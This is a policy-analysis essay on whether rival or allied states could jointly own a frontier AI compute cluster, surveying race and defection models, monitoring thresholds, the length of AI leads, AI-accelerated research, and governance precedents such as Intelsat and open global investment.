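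They illustrate the trust dilemma with a payoff table. Each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The table fits their description only if the first number in each cell is the column player's.) With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. This is why they think verification could work even if it is far from perfect.

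The result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If that payoff were 9, a state would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would cooperate before doing so itself. If it were 11, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and a state would do better to race however much it trusted its rival. Katzke and Futerman justify the low payoff by arguing that even a lone racer would face war, loss of control and upheaval at home. They also assume that states want security and have little interest in expansion, which in Aarne and Petrie's terms puts U(W) close to 1. Katzke and Futerman's model therefore doesn't fit a government that wants to dominate the others.

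*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats the trust dilemma as one of four possible situations. In its model, two states each choose whether to pause or to race, with racing carrying a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both fear catastrophe enough, they pause without needing to trust each other. If they fear it somewhat less, they face the trust dilemma. If they fear coming second more than they fear catastrophe, both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level. In the fourth situation, the leader pauses because it has a good chance of winning anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. That could happen inside a joint cluster if a partner that had fallen behind cared less about the danger than the others did.

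Roussel and colleagues expect pausing to become more attractive because experts and the public increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite polls and open letters, including a 2023 letter with more than 30,000 signatures. But governments will act on that fear only if they share it. Tan points out that the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 as researchers were warning of the danger.

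### How likely detection has to be

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, estimates how much monitoring it would take to deter a secret breakaway. Two countries have agreed to pause frontier development, and in the main example each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep to the pause and 1.0 if both race. If one advances alone undetected, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. These payoffs already include the danger, which is a 10% chance of catastrophe if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Despite this shared danger, a country still does better by cheating than by cooperating when nobody is watching, so the situation is a prisoner's dilemma.

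If the other country finds out in time, it restarts its own programme, and the cheat gets only 1.0. If the probability of detection is q, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2q on average, which is no better than cooperating once q reaches about 32%. At that level of monitoring, a cheat would still succeed about two times in three, but it would be deterred because it would lose more by being caught than it would gain by succeeding.

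These payoffs are all invented, and a larger prize would raise the required chance of detection. If an undetected breakaway were worth 10 and the other payoffs stayed the same, that chance would have to be at least 83%.

Detection also has to come early enough for the others to respond, and Gan's main result is that this time shrinks as the pause continues. At the start of the pause, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. Catching up would take longer than the six-month lag because the follower learns from the leader, and learns less as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme started later would run faster. After a year of pausing, the follower would need only 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years, 5.7 months.

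When the countries have less time to respond, they need more monitoring, which costs more. In the example, after 18.9 months the cost exceeds what they are willing to pay, although neither has visibly gained on the other. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it would rule out the agreement from the start. A follower with as many chips as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for any agreement to work at the example's prices. Nearly equal partners are therefore the hardest to hold together this way, even though a race between them would be the most dangerous.

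A joint cluster would make some of this monitoring easier. Partners with engineers in the building could see what the shared machines were doing, though they would still need another way to find a secret data centre elsewhere. They would also need their own chips and programme to resume racing if they detected cheating, as the country in Gan's example has. If partners had put all their chips in the host's data centres, early warning of a seizure would not enable them to resume the race.

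Katzke and Futerman also consider the risk that monitoring poses to the state being inspected. They draw on Coe and Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare because inspectors have to see enough to confirm compliance but not so much that they endanger that state. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project could meet this condition, as long as states kept its very large data centres separate from the chips that run military AI. Meeting it would become harder, they add, if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far fewer chips.

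### The prize and the danger in a race between laboratories

A race can come from desire for the prize or from indifference to the harm racing might do to others. If desire for the prize is the main cause, partners need to share the prize. If indifference is the main cause, they need to hold each racer responsible for the risks it imposes.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate the two for competing laboratories rather than states. In the paper, three AI companies each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. They spend a fixed 5% on safety and use the rest to serve customers. A company that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any of them wipes out all three. Each company therefore considers the danger to itself but not to the other two.

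The race covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan takes the starting figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Racing companies get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of the real danger. The table compares that race with two alternatives.

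| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule sets the same research share for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Making the prize independent of speed removes 63 of the 69 percentage points of risk that a common rule would remove, or about 91%. On this measure, the prize causes nearly all of the excess danger. But its share depends on which of the two causes Gan removes first. If each company first has to count all the danger that its own research adds, the chance of catastrophe falls to 33%, and the prize accounts for only 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%. When Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe in the original race, the prize accounts for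 69% of the gap if its dependence on speed is removed first, 20% if it is removed second, and 44% on average.

Part of the result is built into the model. Gan assumes that racing companies spend 50% of their computing power on capability research, then sets the prize's sensitivity to speed so that the model produces that figure. This attributes to the contest whatever part of the spending impatience and indifference to others don't explain. The model is better evidence that the two causes multiply each other, since removing either one slows the companies dramatically.

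Danger restrains the companies somewhat, because each can make itself safer by slowing down. But one company cannot do much for the others. If one cuts its research to the level the common rule would set, its rivals slow only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, and that reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule would achieve.

The companies would also slow to the pace of the common rule if each published all its findings immediately, because none could then get ahead. A joint cluster that gave every partner the same access would have a similar effect on its members, provided that none of them did research elsewhere in secret. The comparison with states is limited, however, because Gan's companies compete for customers and keep a business if they come second. They also cannot seize one another's data centres or threaten war, and each company's research share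 is fixed. A state that feared losing its independence would have a stronger reason to race, but also more ways to stop a rival.

### When danger deters a defector

In these models, greater danger makes a state more willing to hold back, except in Tan's suicide region, where each state expects its rival to deploy anyway.

The payoffs from Tan's race show how much depends on that expectation. Let r be the probability that the rival deploys if a state waits. As before, V is the prize, I the cost of deploying, D the loss from ruin and π the chance that the system is safe. If the loser gets nothing, the state does better by waiting when

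(1 − r) × (1 − π)D > πV − I.

The left side is the expected loss the state can avoid by waiting, and the right side is its expected gain from the prize if it goes first. If the rival is certain to deploy, the left side is zero, which is Tan's cancellation. If the rival will hold back, the left side is the full expected loss from deploying.

With the numbers from the previous section (a prize of 50, a cost of 10 and an even chance of safety), the right side is 15. If D is 100, the state waits if it thinks the rival is more than 30% likely to hold back. If D is 1,000, that threshold falls to 3%. So a greater danger can make up for low trust, as long as some trust remains.

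In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control. It therefore builds, because 10% is less than 20%. It would hold back if it thought the chance that China would build it was below 10%.

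For a joint cluster, the danger that matters is the part that a partner can avoid by staying loyal. Katzke and Futerman have in mind an agreement not to build superintelligence, whereas partners in a cluster might be working together to build it. Suppose that the joint project itself carries a probability P₀ of catastrophe. The limit on P(W|D) in Aarne and Petrie's model then becomes

(1 − P₀) / [U(W) × (1 − P(doom))].

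If U(W) is 1.5 and a race would have a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, even a partner certain of winning the race would have no reason to defect from a completely safe joint project. If the joint project were just as dangerous as the race, the limit would be 0.67, the same as with no danger at all. Careful safety work inside the cluster would therefore help keep partners in, because they would have more to lose by leaving.

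Membership matters for the same reason. If every state able to build frontier AI belonged to the cluster, a partner could avoid most of the danger of a race by staying. If the United States and its allies shared a cluster while China ran its own programme, the race would continue whether or not an ally left, so only the extra danger from its own departure would deter that ally. The joint project would also be under pressure to hurry, which would raise P₀.

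Even a very dangerous race might not deter a partner that expected an enormous prize. Suppose that staying is completely safe and that the race has the 75% chance of catastrophe in Gan's scenario. If winning is worth ten times as much as cooperating, a partner would defect whenever P(W|D) exceeded 0.4, so an even chance of winning would be enough. The same danger would deter every partner if winning were worth only twice as much as cooperating.

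## The case that an AI lead would be partial and brief

A partner that expects defection to be worth ten times as much as cooperation will take very large risks. Sceptics doubt that such a prize exists, because they think a better model would give its owner only some kinds of power and that rivals would catch up before the owner could dominate anyone. If they are right, partners in a joint cluster would face roughly the same temptations as those in Urenco and CERN, though states would also have less reason to build the cluster.

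Even a short lead can make defection pay if it brings in enough per round. In the earlier repeated game, a partner earned 1 per round while everyone cooperated and 0.5 per round once cooperation had collapsed. Suppose that each round counts for 0.9 as much as the one before it, and that a partner who breaks away is certain to gain a lead and keep it until the others catch up. If the lead brings in 3 per round, defection pays once the lead lasts three rounds. If it brings in 1.5, the lead has to last seven.

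### From a better model to national power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect it to transform economies and societies, but over decades. Their main reason is that AI methods, applications and adoption each move at a different speed. Narayanan illustrates the stages in a set of slides, in which researchers invent the large language model, a company builds a code editor around it, and individuals start to write simple apps with it. People's habits and expectations change only later, for instance when they come to expect software tailored to each user.

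A partner that defected with the weights of a joint model would have completed only the first of these stages. It would still have to build products and then persuade its companies, ministries and armed forces to reorganise around them. Kapoor said more generally in a Carnegie Endowment podcast that even capable systems need human and institutional choices before they have power in the real world.

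Kalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, traces this emphasis to the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* is about how the spread of technology shapes economic competition. On this view, a country gains more from using an invention widely than from inventing it first. In 2023, Ding and Allan Dafoe applied the history of such technologies to war and thought it unlikely that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. Military strength would still depend mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones, which have to be manufactured.

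Commercial development may also spread military uses quickly. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) likens AI to the combustion engine and suggests that private companies could spread its military applications to many countries, which would limit the advantage of being first. The atomic bomb spread slowly because, according to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, rivals knew the physics but could not easily get the materials and equipment. The article argues that nobody can hoard the ideas behind AI, so the advantage goes to whoever has the computing power, talent and organisations to use them fastest. That is only partly reassuring for a joint cluster, since a host state that seized the data centre would gain computing power as well as ideas.

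Armed forces may adopt AI faster than hospitals or law firms. Lawfare notes that doctors face liability if AI harms a patient, whereas even small gains in speed or precision are an advantage in war. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the defence analyst Paul Scharre estimates that AI accounts for only about 1% of the US defence budget, and he sees the contest with China as one over adoption. He expects the fastest adoption in cyberwarfare, which needs no new factories or supply lines. Slow diffusion therefore protects former partners better against a larger army than against an attack on their networks.

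The argument from history also depends on people doing the work of adoption. In scenarios of a decisive advantage, AI does much of that work by designing and running factories. Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim to have ruled this out. They describe what they regard as the median outcome and give no probabilities. That is reasonable for planning ordinary policy, but it leaves open how likely a decisive advantage is.

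### Ahead of rivals that are close behind

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions whether the first state to build AGI would win everything. Those who expect this often imagine a threshold at which AI defeats anyone who has not yet crossed it. The paper suggests that the distance between rivals may matter more. If AI improves through many levels, a state at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

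They give several reasons why an AI lead may stay small. Improvements at the frontier may become more expensive, while followers can copy methods and train their own models on the answers of the leader's models (distillation). Spies can also steal the leader's model weights. They put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would stop a well-resourced state that made theft a priority. A rival that still fell behind could resort to sabotage.

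In a joint cluster, some of these equalisers would themselves be defection. A partner that copies the weights, for example, shortens the host's lead but breaks the agreement. Good security against copying protects the partners from theft, but it also lengthens the lead of a host that later seizes the cluster.

An intelligence explosion could still open a large gap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply, much as Katzke and Futerman do, that any state might be unable to stay in control of AI that improved so fast. That lowers the chance of winning, but a state that kept control would gain just as much.

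Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a payoff table to show how doubts about the value of winning would affect a race. Each state gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. A state that holds back while the other races gets 0. They first set the payoff for racing alone at 4, then lower it to 3 because the lead may not be decisive, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But at 3, racing still does as well as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so a state with the slightest doubt that its rival will hold back would race. If the payoff for racing alone fell to 2, a state would hold back whenever it thought its rival was more than 50% likely to hold back too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the numbers apart from their order. They also count on deterrence and the other benefits of cooperation to make holding back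 more attractive.

### How long leads have lasted

The best measurements give a rough idea of how long the leading companies stay ahead of everyone else. They compare closed models, whose owners keep the weights, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It found that since January 2026 the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points.

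Researchers calculate this kind of lag by finding the date when a closed model first reached an open model's score. For example, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier, in November 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied the method to a different index, run by the company Artificial Analysis. The table adds results for particular skills from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

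| Skill | Date of result | How far open models lag |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (ECI) | October 2025 | 3 months |
| General capability (ECI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| General capability (Artificial Analysis, for the model GLM-5.2) | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Judging furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cyber capability | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

These lags are short, but they do not show that the gap is closing. The general lag grew slightly between the two ECI results, and the cyber lag is longer than any of the general ones. A state could probably use cyber skills against its former partners sooner than any other AI skills.

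A follower's model can still be very useful. In late October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM 5.3 could exploit security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned these fixes into working one-click attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and other tasks that brought Anthropic's annual revenue rate above $65 billion.

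The lead among closed models has been shorter still. According to Epoch AI's table of scores, OpenAI took the lead with GPT-5 in August 2025 and lost it to Google in November. It regained the lead in December, lost it to Google again in February 2026, and regained it two weeks later. Those four changes after August took less than four months. The uncertainty ranges of the old and new leaders overlapped each time, so some of the changes may not have been real. Both companies are also American, so their competition is only weak evidence of how quickly another state could catch up, particularly if the leading state stopped selling access.

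*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) describes how the US government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading model, over domestic cybersecurity concerns. Allies lost access to it as a side effect. Leicht had argued that being a fast follower might be good enough for them, but now thinks the evidence increasingly suggests that the frontier itself matters. He also notes that companies just behind the frontier are struggling, including xAI, which now rents computing power to Anthropic.

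### Gaps that public scores miss

Public tests may make followers look better than they are, because developers can tune a model to a well-known test more easily than to one whose questions outsiders keep secret. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, compared the two kinds of test and found that public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same correction applied to Epoch's average, the gap would grow from four months to nearly eight. The post also notes that tests could overstate the gap if the companies that host open models for testers run them badly, although its team and some others took care to avoid this.

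A lag in months is also a poor measure of how far ahead the best model is now. When yaroslavvb matched GLM-5.2 to a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, both scored about 51, while the best closed model scored 60. Epoch's 8-point gap is similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI more than eight months to close. A follower that has just reached the leader's level of four months ago may therefore need more than four months to reach the leader's present level.

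Finally, these indexes cover only models that outsiders can test. A laboratory can use a new model for its own research for months before it sells access. If the leader waits six months to release a model and the follower releases its own at once, a public lag of four months means a real lag of ten. If both wait equally long, the public figure is correct. Outsiders can't be sure which case is closer to the truth.

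A state that had seized a joint cluster would have good reasons never to release its best model. Keeping the model secret would stop rivals from distilling it and reserve its help with research for the state. At present, a follower can often buy access to the leader's released model and use it to improve its own, which probably keeps today's gaps smaller than they would be after a breakaway. But former partners would have known the project's methods until the day it split, so they would start closer to the leader than most developers in Epoch's comparison, provided they had enough chips of their own.

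### AI that speeds up AI research

A short lead could still grow into a long one if the leader's AI helped it build the next model sooner. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is handing a growing share of AI development to its own systems, and that this is speeding up the work. Anthropic says AI cannot yet design its own successor without people and may never do so, but could do so before most institutions are ready.

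Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, bring together the main figures that the companies have published:

- Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- When Anthropic compared its model Claude Mythos Preview with human researchers on research decisions in April 2026, the model did better 64% of the time. Claude models released in 2025 had managed 50%.
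- Anthropic staff estimated that using Claude made them about four times as productive.
- OpenAI said that the share of its research computing power that went to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

All of these figures come from companies with an interest in the result, and some measure effort more than progress. Writing more code does not always produce better code, and a share can grow 100-fold if it starts out tiny. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold estimate very likely too high. They cite a survey by METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, in which technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times.

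Cunningham and colleagues then ask whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI does more research, which yields better algorithms. If the effect weakens with each round, progress slows unless people keep adding chips and researchers. If it strengthens, progress speeds up even without more of either, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

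In their calibration, the strength of the loop is the product of three numbers. The return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The effect of efficiency on capability is about 6.5, so a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the ECI. The third number, x, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point. Acceleration sustains itself if

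1 × x × 6.5 > 1,

which means that x has to be above about 0.15, or 15% more research productivity per point.

Nobody has measured x directly. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly from two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. If AI now makes them four times as productive, each of the 16 points raised productivity by about 9%. That figure is probably too high, and it is still below the 15% threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required a total gain of about tenfold over the same period.

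But 9% is an average, and the authors think the effect of each point is rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. The estimate is therefore decent evidence that the feedback was not self-sustaining over the past year and a half, but much weaker evidence about the next model. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration a very loose first draft and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an August 2025 forecasting study on whether effective computing power, which combines chips and algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong forecasting record, gave it 8%.

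Several bottlenecks could stop an acceleration. AI might propose more experiments than the available chips can run, exhaust the easy improvements, or run short of good data. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* expects this kind of friction to keep progress closer to a straight line than to an exponential curve, because adding more AI agents to a problem produces more repetition and waste. Cunningham and colleagues think rapid progress is more likely to come first in work that a computer can check, such as mathematics and software. A breakaway partner's AI might then be excellent at programming but ordinary at commanding troops and managing factories.

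### What a four-month lead could be worth

A gap can matter even if the feedback is not self-sustaining. If a 16-point improvement really made researchers four times as productive, Epoch's 8-point gap would make them about twice as productive. A leader that kept its best model to itself would have that advantage over a follower using the best open model, and could use it to extend its lead.

Suppose instead that neither side gets extra help, and that two projects follow the same path, with one four months behind. The follower always stays four months behind, but how much the leader achieves in those four months depends on the pace of progress. When algorithmic efficiency triples in a year, a four-month lead makes the leader's algorithms about 1.4 times as efficient as the follower's. In Forethought's example of an intelligence explosion, efficiency grows 100,000-fold in a year. If that growth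 were spread evenly over the year, a four-month lead would make the leader's algorithms about 46 times as efficient.

The next table shows how a gap can widen even though the two projects start at today's pace. Each row is a simple curve, not a forecast, and starts with efficiency tripling each year. The rows differ in how much a 1% gain in efficiency speeds up further improvements. If the speedup is more than 1%, the acceleration is self-sustaining.

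| Speed-up from a 1% gain in efficiency | Leader's advantage after 4 months | After 18 months | After 21 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 1% | 1.4 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.5% | 1.5 times | 4.2 times | 33 times |

In the first row, the leader's advantage shrinks even though the time lag never shortens. In the last, the advantage grows slowly for a year and then very quickly. The curve becomes infinite before the end of the 22nd month, which is impossible for a real project, so some bottleneck would have to slow it first. The three rows would be hard to distinguish by measurement in the fourth month, so partners cannot tell from today's short lags which path they are on.

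Even in the last row, the follower reaches the leader's present level four months later, unless the leader prevents it. The lead is decisive only if the leader can use those four months to disable the follower's data centres, cut off its chips or make its weapons useless. Building a large army in that time would be hard, for the reasons Ding and Dafoe give, but a cyberattack might take only days.

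## The case for joint ownership because the stakes are high

Advocates of joint ownership think a lead in AI could be decisive. If one project might end up dominating the world, they would rather several governments controlled it than one government or company. They accept that a partner might try to seize a joint cluster, but a state that built the same AI alone would have sole control from the start.

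The case therefore depends on what would happen without a joint project. Partners in a joint project could restrain one another. Forethought thinks that pooling their resources might also give them a larger lead over outsiders than the United States would have alone, and so more time to pause for safety work. But a joint project would concentrate power more than regulated private companies would. It might also be slow and bureaucratic, and more people would have access to its secrets. Forethought favours a joint project only tentatively.

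Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, ranks three ways to build advanced AI by his own judgement: private companies, a national project, and a partnership of the United States, its allies and leading companies. He puts the allied partnership first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a hostile race and preventing misuse. He puts it second for security, behind a national project, and last for feasibility. He would model the partnership on the F-35 fighter programme, which the US leads and its allies help to pay for, because he thinks AI has too many military uses for a project like CERN.

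### A small share of a very large prize

Larger benefits may also be easier to share. Forethought's history of Intelsat suggests that states will agree more readily if even a small fraction of the benefits is enormously valuable. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom 2025) gives the extreme example that someone who owned 10 solar systems could satisfy most personal wants about as well as someone who owned 1,000 galaxies.

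In Aarne and Petrie's model, if a partner's share already gives its government 90% of everything it could want, winning the whole prize is worth only about 1.1 times as much as cooperating. The model also includes a 10% chance that a race ends in catastrophe, so even a partner certain to win the race would gain nothing by defecting.

This argument holds for wealth but not for power. As Bostrom acknowledges, many actors also care about their position relative to others, and no amount of wealth would reassure a government whose neighbour could overthrow it. Partners would therefore have to share control of the AI as well as the income from it. Intelsat is the main precedent for dividing control of a strategic technology among unequal states.

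### How Intelsat divided control

In the early 1960s, the United States was far ahead in communications satellites and could have built a global network alone. The government wanted a quick success in the space race and a network that also reached poorer countries. It doubted that AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, would build such a network. European governments considered threatening to set up a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. In 1964, the US, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European states founded Intelsat to own and manage a single network. Members supplied capital and paid for what they used, and they received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the technical information. COMSAT, a private company that the US government had set up for the purpose, ran the system.

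A member's votes depended on its expected use of the network, which the founders estimated from telephone traffic. According to MacAskill and Hadshar, who wrote the 2025 history for Forethought, this gave the United States 60.1%. The founders' shares shrank as others joined, but the newcomers together could hold no more than 17%, which kept the American share above a floor of 50.5%. (Reducing 60.1% by 17% gives 49.9%, so the original share was probably closer to 61%.)

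The US could therefore veto anything, but it needed other members' votes for the most important decisions. Fourteen kinds of decision required its votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least some European members had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if the members were deadlocked after 60 days. In practice, the members took most decisions unanimously.

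These arrangements were temporary, and the US expected to have less power under the permanent ones. The permanent agreement took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40%, however much the US used the network. Intelsat also took over management from COMSAT, in a transition that lasted until 1979. It kept a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for over a decade, then lost business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables. After the Cold War, the US had less reason to win goodwill through satellites, and in 2001 the members privatised Intelsat.

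Intelsat is good evidence that a dominant state will sometimes share ownership and later give up its majority. But everyone involved in 1964 expected the American lead to shrink. The US cared most about early choices, such as the type of satellite, so it gave up control that was losing value. In an intelligence explosion, control would become more valuable each month. MacAskill and Hadshar accept that the US might be less willing to make the same trade if its dominance were growing.

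MacAskill and Hadshar discuss other differences between satellites and AGI. The satellite communications market is worth about $23 billion, compared with more than $600 billion for AI even before AGI. AGI would also matter far more to armed forces, which built their own classified satellite systems outside Intelsat. A member that seized Intelsat would have gained a telephone and television network, but one that seized an AI cluster might be able to use it to defeat the other members. They suggest limiting full access to a few close allies.

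The US also depends on its allies more than it did in 1964, particularly for chips and chipmaking machines. This gives the allies more say over the terms, but their leverage may not last. MacAskill and Hadshar note that the US could develop its own chip industry or acquire enough chips to build AGI. They leave open whether anyone could enforce the members' commitments once one of them had a decisive strategic advantage. Intelsat is not evidence either way, because satellites never gave any member such an advantage.

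### The votes in "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's 2026 plan, also by MacAskill, adapts these rules to an AI project with nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The US would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that agree not to train frontier models themselves. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other governments, companies and individuals. Only countries would have votes, in proportion to their equity.

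Most decisions need a simple majority, so the US could make them alone. Major decisions include the AI's guiding principles, when to deploy a model, whether to release its weights, and any change to the treaty. The main proposal requires these to have two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine), but the draft treaty in the appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes.

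The founders' consent matters a great deal because companies can buy equity but cannot vote. If two-thirds means two-thirds of the votes that members can cast, the American share depends on who buys the equity.

| Who can vote | US share of the votes | Can the US reach two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Countries hold all the equity | 52% | No, it needs 14.7 points more |
| Companies hold the 23% for sale | 67.5% | Yes |
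| Only the founders vote, before any sales | 77.6% | Yes |

The last row assumes that countries in good standing receive profits from their 10% but no votes, which the plan leaves unclear. If so, the US could pass any major decision alone on the draft treaty's first day, including amendments to the treaty. If the two-thirds threshold instead applies to all equity, the US would always need outside support. It would need 14.7 of the 48 points that others hold, or about 31%, almost the same proportion as at Intelsat.

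Even then, the other founders could not block a decision by themselves under the draft treaty. If countries bought all of the equity for sale, the US could combine its 52% with those countries' 23% and pass a decision without any of the other eight founders. Under the main proposal, any four founders could block a major decision, and the US would need at least five of the others to pass one. A treaty like this should therefore include a requirement for founders' consent, and say whether unsold and non-voting shares count towards the total.

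Neither rule would stop the US from seizing the data centres on its soil, because it would not need anyone's vote to do so. The other members could not vote to punish it either, because enforcing the agreement is a major decision and they would have at most 48% of the votes. The draft does not suspend the vote of a member accused of breaking the rules. A simple majority would also decide anything not listed as a major decision, and the choice of who guards the buildings is apparently not listed. The plan relies on kill switches and split model weights to guard against American defection.

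Voting would be more useful against misuse by lawful means. Under the main proposal, the US could not order the project to train an AI loyal to the American president without persuading five other founders. Otherwise, it would have to break the treaty openly, which would warn the others and might deter some of its own officials and engineers. That protection helps only if the others can still act on the warning.

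The founding terms would be temporary, as Intelsat's were. The draft calls for permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first, and by then the American position might be much stronger.

### Shareholders instead of partner governments

Bostrom would rather build on existing companies than create a new organisation. In his model, Open Global Investment, one or more companies develop AGI and people around the world can buy their shares. Foreign governments, including rivals of the host state, can also invest. A company could limit each country to 20%, for example, and sell shares with more votes only to citizens of countries that accept common safety rules. The host would still regulate the company, but would promise not to nationalise it, impose punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell.

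He argues that countries could do this quickly, since company law already exists and private investors would supply the money. It would also spread the gains more widely than an American national project, which would exclude about 96% of the world's population. Foreign shareholders would have a vote and a claim on profits without needing access to the weights, so a minority partner would have less chance to copy the weights than if its engineers worked inside a joint project.

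The host government remains the main threat. Bostrom thinks an AGI company might be more exposed to seizure than a weapons manufacturer. It could earn vast profits and be central to national security, and the public might blame it for job losses. He proposes several protections:

- Governments could promise to respect the company's property, ideally in laws and treaties.
- The company could hold intellectual property through foreign subsidiaries and put data centres and model weights abroad, so that a seizure at home would miss part of the business.
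- Foreign governments could hold the keys to a kill switch, with no single country able to use it alone.
- Politicians and wealthy people in the host state could own shares, which would give them a personal reason to oppose a seizure.

Bostrom emphasizes domestic shareholders. Mining companies do something similar in countries with weak courts, where they invite prominent local families to invest. Domestic shareholders should help protect the company if the government wants to take all of it. They would help less if the government took only the foreigners' shares, because the domestic investors might end up with more. Bostrom answers that an attack on some owners could weaken everyone's property rights. That should worry investors in an ordinary economy, but a government with a decisive strategic advantage might not need their confidence.

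A host could also cut foreign shareholders off from the AI without taking their shares. In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its model Claude Mythos 5, ten days after European organisations first gained access. It lifted the order on 1 July, according to Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey in *Access is Not Safety*. While the order was in force, foreign shareholders would have kept their shares but could not have used the model to protect their countries' networks. Bostrom expects that rivals such as China would keep their own AI projects for this reason, even if they owned part of an American one.

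His model therefore protects income better than it protects power. He intends it mainly for the period before full superintelligence and expects that governments may need quite different arrangements afterwards. Foreign investors would still want to know whether the host would honour their claims when that period ended.

### A partnership without the United States

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's 2025 blueprint instead proposes a partnership of "AI bridge powers", mid-sized economies that have strong AI research but cannot sustain frontier development alone. It argues that if these countries adopt American or Chinese AI, the supplier can cut them off, take their data or raise the price, but if they limit its use, their economies and armed forces may fall behind. The blueprint predicts that a few developers will take most of the market, because a frontier model costs a great deal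 to train but little to supply to each extra customer.

Pooling would let the partners share the fixed cost. The blueprint projects that the leading computing cluster will cost about $21 billion by 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025, though it warns that these figures are unreliable. It also counts 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers who either work in or come from countries other than the United States and China. Some might return for a well-funded project with a public purpose. The partners would build a few core facilities and link other data centres to them. They would also bet on new methods, since they could not match American spending in the near term.

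The plan faces practical limits. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, who contributed to the blueprint, estimate that Europe has about a tenth of the United States' operational AI computing power, and they expect the gap to stay large until at least 2030. New techniques can spread one training run across several countries, but nobody has shown that the most promising ones work at the scale of the largest models. The partners would still buy American chips.

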